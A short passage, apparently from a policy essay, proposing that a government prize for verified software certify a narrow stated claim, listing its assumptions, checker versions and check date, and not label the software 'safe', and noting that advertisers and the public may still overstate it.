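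The organisers should avoid the word "safe" and certify a specific claim, such as "Version 2.3 meets the attached specification for messages of up to 256 bytes." The certificate would also list the assumptions, the versions of both checkers and the date of the last check. Companies might still shorten this to "government-certified safe" in their advertising. The prize contract could forbid that and let the government withdraw the certificate, but it couldn't stop journalists or customers from concluding that the software is safe.
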